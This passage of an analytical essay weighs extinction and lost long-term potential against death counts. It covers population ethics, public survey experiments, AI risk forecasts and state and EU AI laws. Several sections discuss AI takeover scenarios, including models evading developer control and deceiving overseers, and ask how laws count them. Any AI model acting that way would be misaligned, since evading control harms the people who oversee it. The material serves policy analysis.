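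Absolute priority for long-term potential is hard to defend when probabilities are tiny. In the earlier choice between saving a billion people for certain and cutting extinction risk by 10^-20, a government that put potential first would have to cut the risk even if the future would contain only 10 billion people. The cut would then save a ten-billionth of a life in expectation. Maximizing expected value would require such a choice only if the future were enormous.

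Always putting lives first leads to the opposite absurdity. Cutting one person's risk of death by one part in 10^20 would matter more than halving the chance of a takeover that killed nobody but destroyed all of humanity's potential. Almost every policy has a slight effect on both risks, so exact ties on the first measure would hardly ever occur, and in practice the second measure would have no influence.

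A defender could apply the priority only to changes in risk larger than one in a million. But then reducing the risk by 1.1 in a million would matter more than saving a billion lives, while reducing it by 0.9 in a million might not matter more than saving one life.

A similar problem arises for the size of the loss. Thornley shows in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that lexical views imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that a great many populations are incomparable. The same reasoning applies if we start with the loss of all potential and shrink it in tiny steps until almost nothing is lost. If the full loss is worse than any number of deaths but the smallest loss isn't, then either the priority of lost potential over deaths ends at one tiny step, or a wide range of cases are incomparable. An arbitrary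 cut-off is hard to defend, and with widespread incomparability the priority would no longer guide many decisions.

### Limits on adding up claims

In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident in a television station's transmitter room traps a worker, who suffers painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks it should interrupt the match however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as the worker's and nobody experiences the viewers' combined disappointment.

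Losing a whole life is a serious harm, but Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that future people typically have only extremely weak claims to our help, because any one of them is so unlikely to benefit. She reaches this conclusion whether she judges claims by people's prospects beforehand or by how things turn out. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, her argument depends on uncertainty and doesn't treat future lives as less valuable.

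Suppose a hospital can spend its money either on saving a patient, who would then live 40 more years, or on reducing extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. For a future person who is certain to be born if humanity survives and who would live for 80 years, the reduction is worth 0.1% of that life, or about a month. Any particular possible person is very unlikely to be born even if humanity survives, so the real figure is far smaller. If only the strongest individual claim counts, the hospital should treat the patient, whether there are 10 billion possible future people or 10^52.

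But this reasoning also counts against protecting people who are alive today. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures would cut each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. For someone with 40 years left, that is worth about eight days of life. Comparing these claims one at a time would favour treating a single patient over a package that saves an expected 181,500 lives. It would also count against many vaccines and road safety measures, which reduce a small risk for each of many people.

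A defender could instead judge claims by how things turn out. If the package prevents a catastrophe, the real people it saves from death will have claims as strong as the patient's. The defender then has to decide how much to discount those claims for the likelihood that the package will prevent nothing.

A weaker limit lets claims add up if each one is serious enough compared with the claim on the other side. A thousand people's lost legs might outweigh one death, though no number of headaches would. This fits many people's judgements better than refusing to add anything, but it doesn't settle the case of extinction, because we would still have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying is more like a lost leg or a headache.

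Greaves and MacAskill argue in their paper on strong longtermism that moral limits on doing the most good give way when the stakes are high enough. Most people would break a promise if doing so saved a city, but not for a slightly better result. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that at least 10^24 expected future lives are at stake, and they think the case for protecting the long-term future can therefore override such limits.

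This argument is persuasive about promises and about people's freedom to put their own projects first. It is weaker against Scanlon, because the stakes are astronomical only if we add up the claims of vast numbers of people, and he objects to adding them up. On his view, even a trillion viewers would not strengthen the case for leaving the worker in pain. But a strict limit on adding up claims would require us to treat one patient instead of making extinction less likely, however large the reduction in risk, as long as each person's claim is weaker than the patient's. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to let some claims add up, and then the number of future people matters again.

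### Choosing without a full scale

Governments have to make decisions before philosophers settle these disputes. Suppose one is considering four policies, with these expected results:

| Policy | Expected deaths | Expected loss of potential |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 million | 2% |
| Mixed | 60 million | 2.2% |
| Wasteful | 110 million | 2.3% |
| Lifesaving | 20 million | 4% |

The government can start by eliminating any policy that is worse than another on every measure. The wasteful policy causes more deaths than the cautious one and loses more potential, so no exchange rate between deaths and potential could justify choosing it. This leaves three policies that the government can't yet rank. Elimination also becomes less useful as the number of measures grows, because a policy that does badly on most of them may do best on one.

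A range of exchange rates can narrow the choice further. Suppose the government's advisers agree that losing 1% of potential is as bad as somewhere between 50 million and 1 billion deaths. Compared with the cautious policy, the lifesaving policy prevents 80 million deaths but loses another 2% of potential, which is as bad as at least 100 million deaths, so the government can reject it. The mixed policy prevents 40 million deaths but loses another 0.2% of potential, so it is better than the cautious policy only if a 1% loss is as bad as fewer than 200 million deaths. The advisers' range includes rates above and below 200 million, so it doesn't settle which of these two policies is better.

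The range is also open to dispute. Someone who gives lost potential no weight would put the rate at zero, and someone who expects 10^16 future lives would put it at 100 trillion deaths for each 1%. A range wide enough to include both would rule out only the wasteful policy.

Even an agreed range can lead to mistakes when decisions come one after another. A government might replace the cautious policy with the mixed one, since neither is better at every rate in the range. Later, for the same reason, it might replace the mixed policy with one that has 105 million expected deaths and a 2.05% loss. It would then have a policy that is worse than the cautious one on both measures. To avoid this, it has to compare each new policy with those it has given up, but that doesn't determine which policy to choose at the start.

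The government could instead weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be right. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that many people think extinction would be a tragedy but agree less about why. Suppose the government is 90% confident in an equivalence view and 10% confident in a total view on which 10^14 future lives are at stake. On the total view, losing 1% of potential is as bad as a trillion deaths. The weighted average is 100 billion deaths for each 1% of potential lost, so the total view largely determines the result despite its small weight. Any confidence at all in a view that gives potential absolute priority would have an even stronger effect.

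To prevent this, the government could score the policies from 0 to 1 under each theory, with 1 for the policy that the theory ranks highest and 0 for the lowest. After it drops the wasteful policy, the scores are:

| Policy | Equivalence view | Total view | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lifesaving | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The mixed policy scores best when the equivalence view has a weight between about 17% and 64%. But supporters of the total view could reasonably object that this scoring gives both theories the same influence at equal weights, even though far more is at stake under the total view.

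The result also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose a new policy is added with a billion expected deaths and a 1.9% loss of potential. The government can't eliminate it, because it does best on potential. On the equivalence view, it is so much worse than the other policies that their scores move close together, and the cautious policy now has the highest average, at about 0.94 against 0.91 for the mixed one. Adding a policy that the government would never adopt therefore changes its decision. The method also has no clear way to include a theory on which some of the policies are incomparable, because such a theory doesn't provide a complete set of scores.

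## Experiments on how people rank catastrophes

A government that can't settle which moral theory is right might ask the public how bad different catastrophes would be. Health services already use public surveys to decide how bad an illness is. Psychologists have started asking similar questions about extinction, and small changes in wording change the answers a lot.

### Parfit's comparison as a survey

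Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted Parfit's comparison of two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

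Each participant saw one of five versions. The first is the control version described above. In the second, the victims are zebras. In the third, the catastrophe kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. The fourth adds a reminder that humanity could have a long future, even after a catastrophe that kills most people. The fifth describes a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity reaches unless it goes extinct.

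The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The last two groups saw only two versions.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
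|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility, no killing | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the control version, most people answered as Parfit had predicted. But the share who agreed with Parfit's own view more than tripled in both countries when the researchers described a very good future.

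These answers imply a rough exchange rate between extinction risk and expected deaths. People who choose the second difference judge extinction to be more than twice as bad as the 80% catastrophe. With 8.2 billion people alive, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.56 billion, and extinction kills another 1.64 billion. If every death counts equally and humanity would otherwise recover fully, the second difference is greater only if losing the future is worse than 4.92 billion deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk would then be worse than 131 million expected deaths. Most people's answers imply a rate below 131 million in the control version and above it in the version with a very good future. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, counted at full weight, would make the lost future about two million times the 4.92 billion threshold.

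### Why the answers change

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences. They designed the zebra and sterility versions to weaken people's focus on immediate harm, and in Britain each version roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The American evidence from the sterility version is weaker, because a difference that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The zebra result may also arise because people care about zebras mainly as a species and about humans mainly as individuals, in which case the zebra and human versions measure different values.

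Forgetting about the future can explain only part of the control result, because even after the reminder, half the British participants and most of the Americans thought the first difference was greater. Some who changed their answer may have taken the reminder as a hint about what the researchers wanted to hear.

The version with a very good future changes several things at once. Participants read that the future will be long and happy, that humanity will recover from the 80% catastrophe, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The control version does not include the assurance of recovery, so a participant who expected the survivors never to rebuild could reasonably think that the 80% catastrophe did most of the damage. Stating the death tolls as percentages may also have encouraged people to compare 80 with 20.

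In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, but on average they expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. Participants were close to neutral on whether a new happy person makes the world better, one of the main questions dividing person-affecting from impersonal views.

### Bad, but not the top priority

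*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked how much priority people would give to preventing extinction. Across its two American surveys and one Chinese survey, 66–70% of people said extinction within about a century would be bad, and 7–9% said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for calling it bad included the pain of those who die, the loss of all human progress, and a duty to protect future generations. People value things that a death count leaves out, at least when researchers offer them as reasons.

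The priority people gave to reducing extinction risk depended heavily on how the researchers asked about it. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other goals, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

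Many participants in the first sample also gave inconsistent answers. The median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% for extinction to be the top priority. For 71% of participants, the required chance was higher than their own estimate. At least a third of participants must therefore have agreed that extinction should be the highest priority while giving figures that implied it was not likely enough.

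Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first stated how likely a risk to a city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered how likely they said human extinction would have to be to become the top priority, from a median of 20% to 9.5%, but it did not raise the priority they gave to preventing extinction over healthcare, education and other goals.

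Judged by expected deaths, 9.5% is still a very high threshold. Someone who would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain should do the same for all of humanity at a risk of about 0.012%, because 8,200 times as many people would die. People may have had other reasons for setting a high threshold, such as doubt that governments could reduce the risk.

In a further experiment, 568 Americans either took a 10–15 minute lesson in expected value or went straight to the questions. Most of those who took the lesson passed its practice trials, but the trained group gave extinction no higher priority than the untrained group did. The trained group's median estimate of the likelihood of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. This is some evidence against the idea that people would put extinction first if they understood the calculation. It is consistent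 with the effect of Schubert's reminder, because the reminder changed judgments of how bad extinction is, while the lesson was meant to change decisions about spending.

### AI and future generations

The available surveys about AI measure how likely people think a disaster is, or whether they have thought of it at all. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event were asked beforehand how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their average estimate was about 50%, far above the median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, so its views are a poor guide to the public's. Because the question combined the two outcomes, we can't tell from the answers whether people consider a takeover that spares everyone as bad as one that kills them. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the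 US public is now aware of AI xrisk* measured how many of 300 people mentioned AI when listing three possible causes of extinction.

Coleman and colleagues gave AI as one example among several. They had one American sample rank specific causes of extinction by likelihood, but left it to later work to test whether naming a single cause changes people's judgments. An experiment on AI would need at least one version in which AI systems take control without killing anyone, because deaths and lost potential differ most in that case.

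Research on future generations has used more direct trade-offs. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) begin with a choice between saving one life today and possibly saving ten tomorrow, and note that earlier studies usually found that people's moral attitudes favour the present. Such choices involve uncertainty, so people may favour the present without thinking that future lives matter less.

In the survey behind *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, people struggled with abstract questions about the value of future lives but could choose between saving one life today and a larger number in 500 years. The write-up includes the remark that 500 years away feels no different from 1,000 or 5,000. If most people feel this way, their answers will hardly depend on how long they expect humanity to last, which has an enormous effect on the future-lives multiplier. The question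 is also about saving people who will exist, so it doesn't measure how bad it would be if they never existed, which is what matters for extinction.

### Large numbers of deaths

Even a survey about deaths alone may not produce a reliable scale. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act* (2007), argues that death statistics don't arouse feeling and so don't make people act. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer lives were at risk overall, an effect they called psychophysical numbing.

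The effect has not replicated consistently. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the original studies with a total of 4,799 people. A typical choice is between saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 and saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Both repeats of one study found numbing, but in all three repeats of the other, people showed the opposite preference, for saving the smaller proportion.

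Related findings are also mixed. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* found that people used fewer emotional words as reported cases and deaths rose, though this may be because they had grown used to the pandemic. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* did not find that charity appeals about one person work better than appeals about many.

If numbing occurs, it could help explain Schubert's control result. If the badness people feel grew with the square root of the number of deaths, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity would feel 89% as bad as one that kills everyone. The first difference would then feel more than eight times as large as the second, instead of four times as it is in deaths. Someone could give the future substantial weight and still judge the first difference to be greater.

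The square-root assumption also makes one large accident seem better than many small ones. A 1% chance of 100 deaths has an expected badness of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single certain death, although expected deaths are equal. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of how people make such choices. They define catastrophe aversion as preferring the option whose possible losses vary less when expected losses are the same, and they found more evidence against it than for it. This evidence counts against the claim that the public considers deaths worse when they happen together.

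Studies of fear seem to show the opposite. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* compares an event that kills 100 people at once with one that kills 10 people a year for ten years. People react much more strongly to the first. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died on the roads.

The paper offers an explanation other than bias, based on how population losses accumulate. If the deaths come at the start of each year, the sudden event causes the loss of 1,000 years of life within the decade, and the gradual one causes the loss of 550. A person who counted life years could reasonably fear the sudden event more, even though the death toll is the same.

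However, *The Risks We Dread* found that fear doesn't keep rising with the death toll. In its experiment, people feared a risk that would kill 100 people in Germany more than one that would kill 10, but feared one that would kill 1,000 no more than one that would kill 100. When the victims were people in Egypt or German tourists there, the number made no significant difference. The conflict with Rheinberger and Treich's review may arise partly because fearing an event is different from choosing a policy to prevent it. All these death tolls are also millions of times smaller than those in Schubert's survey, so neither set of findings is a reliable guide to judgments about extinction.

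### Whether public judgment should set the exchange rate

One reason to use public judgment is that the alternative gives the choice to a small and unusual group. In Schubert's control version, 86% of the existential risk group found extinction uniquely bad, compared with about a fifth of the public. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* makes a similar complaint about AI companies, arguing that many AI developers hold or lean towards utilitarian views that could imply AIs should replace humanity. Citizens also have a strong claim to help decide what matters because they pay for prevention and bear the risks.

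Some apparent errors in public judgment may also be sensible. *From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty* argues that aversion to losses can be reasonable when small risks accumulate towards ruin, an outcome from which nobody can recover. But that defence has limited use here, because most people in the control version did not treat the one irreversible outcome as special.

Critics can reply that feelings about mass death are a bad basis for policy. Slovic concludes that moral feelings alone are inadequate, and that people also need moral argument and international law to respond properly to genocide. Schubert and colleagues doubt that the answers from their control group reflect people's considered views. They note that people who did better on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This correlation can't show that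 the more reflective answer is morally correct. Surveys also can't include future people, although their existence is part of what is at stake.

The control result fits a death count better than a measure of lost potential, but the result for a very good future fits lost potential better. Neither percentage can show which measure is right, just as a majority in favour of factory farming wouldn't show that animals' suffering doesn't matter. A government could still use public judgment for the moral part of the exchange rate and other evidence for the factual part. Historians and scientists are the people to ask how likely humanity is to recover from losing 80% of its people, but no experts have comparable authority on how much the lives of people who might never exist should count.

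A better survey would ask directly for the exchange rate between deaths and lost potential. Researchers could combine two of Schubert's versions and ask people to choose between preventing a catastrophe that kills a certain number of people, after which humanity recovers fully, and preventing one that kills nobody but leaves everyone sterile. They could vary the number of deaths to find where each person's answer changes. Someone who switched at 2 billion deaths would be treating that many deaths as equally bad as universal sterility, or 20 million deaths for each 1% of potential. The figure would be lower after subtracting the harm of childlessness to people now alive. Researchers would need to repeat the question with different descriptions of the future, and give people time to discuss it, before a government could rely on the range of answers.

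## What forecasters, funders and AI laws count

No survey has asked the public how many deaths would be as bad as a given loss of humanity's potential, but forecasters, donors and legislators have already had to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Forecasters and American legislators mostly count deaths and money. Donors who worry about the long-term future pay for reductions in existential risk. These donors could therefore see an AI takeover that killed nobody as the worst possible outcome, though it might not count as a catastrophe in a forecasting tournament.

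### Forecasts of death and of disempowerment

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

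A takeover that kills no one counts as neither. A war that kills 99% of people doesn't count as extinction, even if civilization never recovers, because the 82 million survivors are far above the cutoff of 5,000.

The institute later tried to ask about existential catastrophe itself, which it defined as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for a million years. The organisers had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia. One critic thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from AI, since AI systems that took over would probably run a booming economy and keep some people alive.

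AI Impacts counts disempowerment as well as extinction. It asks AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers to its newest survey were collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median had been 5% a year earlier. Only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

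The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel of experts also gave a figure of 10%, but for a different event. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. With today's population, a 10% chance of this event means at least 82 million expected deaths. A 10% answer to the AI Impacts question could mean 820 million expected deaths if the researcher is thinking only of extinction, or none if the researcher is thinking only of outcomes in which nobody dies.

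| Question | What counts | Median answer for AI | Does a takeover that kills nobody count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% (specialists) or 2.13% (superforecasters) by 2100 | No |
| XPT, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% or 0.38% by 2100 | No |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10%, with no date | Yes, if it is severe and permanent |
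| 2026 panel, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | 10% by 2100 with rapid progress, 2% with slow | No |
| 2026 panel, major harm | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 | Only if it does that much damage |

The 2026 panel also answered questions about harms that don't necessarily kill people. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Countries can recover from authoritarian rule, so this isn't a forecast of lock-in. In a separate survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay flat even if AI advances rapidly.

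### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of its question. In the 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median was 5% for the general version but 10% when the question named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. It was probably higher because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A third version asked only about the next 100 years, and its median was also 5%.

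Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Answers do look different when the question is open. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, also reported by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about disinformation.

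The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording. In a survey connected with the XPT, 912 college graduates gave a median 5% chance of extinction by 2100. When the researchers gave the same people examples of unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. With today's population, that lowers expected deaths from 410 million to about 410. Specialists and superforecasters would probably be less affected because they are more used to small probabilities, but nobody knows how much less.

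Expert panels can also disagree because they define catastrophe so differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected ratings from 272 experts over three rounds, sharing their reasoning with each other between rounds. The experts judged that, if current practices continue, 18 of 24 AI risks each have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of an event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2031.

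Some of this gap must come from overlap, since a cyberattack might also involve competitive pressure or dangerous capabilities. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 272 experts could also count civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. To turn their percentages into expected deaths, one would first have to know how many of the catastrophes they imagined would kill anyone.

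### From a forecast to a sum of money

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, borrows Shulman and Thornley's method to put a price on the superforecasters' answers. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the calculation is:

1. A 1% chance of losing a projected population of about 10.35 billion is 103.5 million expected deaths, of which 3.9 million are American.
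2. Cutting the risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, saves an expected 39,000 American lives.
3. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $273 billion.
4. Discounting by 3% a year from 2100 leaves about $27 billion.

If the US government valued everyone's life as much as an American's, the same cut would be worth $722 billion. Cutting the extinction risk from AI by a hundredth would be worth about eight times as much under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters', because the specialists put the risk at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

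According to the post, these figures leave out people who would never be born and place every death at the end of the period, when discounting reduces their weight most. They also use a death toll of exactly 10% of people for catastrophes, the minimum the question allows. For AI, this gives 22 million expected deaths from catastrophe by 2100, fewer than the 39.3 million from extinction. But almost any extinction would also be a catastrophe by the tournament's definition. Counting extinction at its full death toll and other catastrophes at 10% gives a minimum of about 57 million expected deaths.

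The calculation also gives no value to preventing a takeover without deaths, or to preventing lasting damage beyond the deaths themselves.

### Prices per basis point

Donors who want to protect long-term potential sometimes compare projects by the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. A basis point equals 100 microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. A reader of the XPT post recalled an estimate that some projects could reduce the risk by a basis point for about $100 million, or $1 million per microdoom. Other people's estimates varied widely. The same reader had never seen such a calculation justify a grant.

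A price per basis point can mean what it costs to reduce the risk by that much or what the reduction is worth. The superforecasters put extinction risk at 1%, so the $27 billion in the calculation above is what one basis point would be worth to the US government. Cost is much harder to estimate. In Jones's main case, Americans would spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade to reduce the risk by 33 basis points. That works out to roughly $1.3 trillion per basis point, 13,000 times the price the reader recalled. The gap arises because Jones assumed that even enormous spending would reduce the risk only slightly, whereas the lower estimate is based on the assumption that a few well-chosen projects would be very effective.

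If $100 million does cut the risk of catastrophe by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), and each catastrophe avoided would have killed everyone, the money saves an expected 820,000 people now alive, at about $122 each. The reader put the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, at around $5,000. On these figures, a donor who gave no weight to future generations should still pay for the risk reduction. But preventing a takeover that would have killed nobody saves no lives. Reducing the risk would save as many lives as spending the same money on bed nets if about one in 41 of the avoided catastrophes would have killed everyone and the rest nobody.

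Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023 to compare work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare. The model gives results in DALYs averted per $1,000 and uses random simulation, as Jones did. Users can change the assumptions about a project's chance of having any effect, its chance of making matters worse, and the future it would protect.

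The last of these makes by far the largest difference. If reducing extinction risk by one basis point costs $100 million, $1,000 saves about 330 years of life, counting only people now alive and assuming each has 40 years left. The same $1,000 spent on bed nets saves 8 years, at $5,000 a life. With 10 billion people alive at any time, counting future people raises the 330 years to about 100,000 if extinction risk stays at 1% a century, and to 10 billion if humanity is certain to last a billion years after avoiding this catastrophe.

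A project's expected benefit also depends on its chance of doing harm. A project with a 60% chance of reducing the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount has a fifth of the expected benefit of one that is sure to reduce it by that amount. AI safety research that also speeds up AI development might have odds like these. This fivefold difference is still much smaller than the difference between the futures. Whichever future the user chooses, results in DALYs don't count a takeover that leaves people healthy as a loss.

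### Thresholds in law and company policy

California's SB 53 is the first of the two American state laws on the most capable AI models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the scenarios covered, which include helping someone make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control.

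The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds. The required number of victims changed in both states. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York's original law required at least 100 people to be killed or seriously injured, and an earlier draft before the California State Assembly required more than 100.

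These numbers determine which risks a developer has to manage and report, but not how much weight each one gets. An incident that kills 51 people is in the same legal category as extinction. New York forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither state requires a company to weigh a small chance of losing humanity's future against a larger chance of killing 51 people.

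OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sets a higher threshold. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI assigns models to capability levels based on the harm they could enable, so a model can reach a level before it has hurt anyone. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one at the "Critical" level could open up new ones.

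By pairing a number of people with a sum of money, each definition implies a rough exchange rate:

| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm | At least 50 killed | $100 billion | $2 billion |
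| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

Nobody designed these pairings of deaths and money as exchange rates, and the values they imply per death differ by a factor of up to 20,000. Only the state laws come close to the $14.2 million that US transport officials use as the value of a statistical life. Using any of the others to convert deaths into money would be a mistake.

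### Harms that a court can count

Lawyers have good reasons to prefer deaths and property damage as measures of harm. A company needs to know in advance what the law requires, and a regulator must be able to prove a violation. Investigators can count the dead, value a destroyed power station and trace both to an incident. Nobody could prove in court that an event had destroyed half of humanity's potential, because the evidence would lie in the distant future and the judge would have to choose a theory of value and a threshold α. Forecasters face the same difficulty when they need a question that someone can eventually mark right or wrong.

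Countable harms can also serve as proxies for worse ones. A company that prevents its models from helping to make a weapon that could kill 51 people has probably made it harder to build one that could kill billions. The proxy works less well for takeover. Both states list evading the developer's control, but it counts only if there is a material risk that it will contribute to enough deaths, injuries or property damage. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, says that loss of control is a reportable incident in New York if it causes death or injury. Deception that undermines a developer's controls outside testing can be reportable without any injury, but only if it increases catastrophic risk, which the law defines by victims and damage.

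A regulator could argue that any model able to escape human control might foreseeably kill 50 people. The law would then cover a violent takeover before it happened, and perhaps also a takeover in which AI systems stole a billion dollars' worth of property. A gradual, voluntary handover of decisions to AI systems would be much harder to include, because it involves no single incident and perhaps no victim. According to Goodwin, California also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the definition would not cover a federal government that used AI to entrench itself by legal means. It would also not cover suffering among digital minds, unless the courts came to regard them as people.

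The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without numbers. The risk must come from the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The act's 2025 code of practice names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An AI takeover would clearly count even if it killed nobody. But the code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could estimate the same chance of losing control and make opposite decisions about releasing a model.

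## Models of when to build advanced AI

Companies and governments could try to calculate an acceptable level of risk instead of choosing one by judgement. Economists and philosophers have built models that weigh the benefits of advanced AI against the chance that it ends humanity, and some also calculate the best time to build it. Their results differ widely, mostly because the models maximise different things. In one model, a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would still raise people's life expectancy. In another calculation, lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

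### The value of the whole future

In 2003 Bostrom asked how a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of happiness over all time, should view delays to technology. He supposed that humanity could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. If 10 billion people lived around each of its roughly 10^13 stars, every second of delay would prevent more than 10 trillion lives. Faster progress therefore looks more valuable than almost anything else people could do.

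But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could hardly delay space settlement by more than decades. Let T be the length of the future in years, p humanity's chance of reaching it, and Δ the amount by which a delay of d years raises that chance. The delay is worthwhile if

(p + Δ) × (T − d) > p × T

If the future would last a billion years and a delay raises humanity's chance of reaching it from 80% to 81%, any delay shorter than about 12 million years is worthwhile. Bostrom's figure was that each percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

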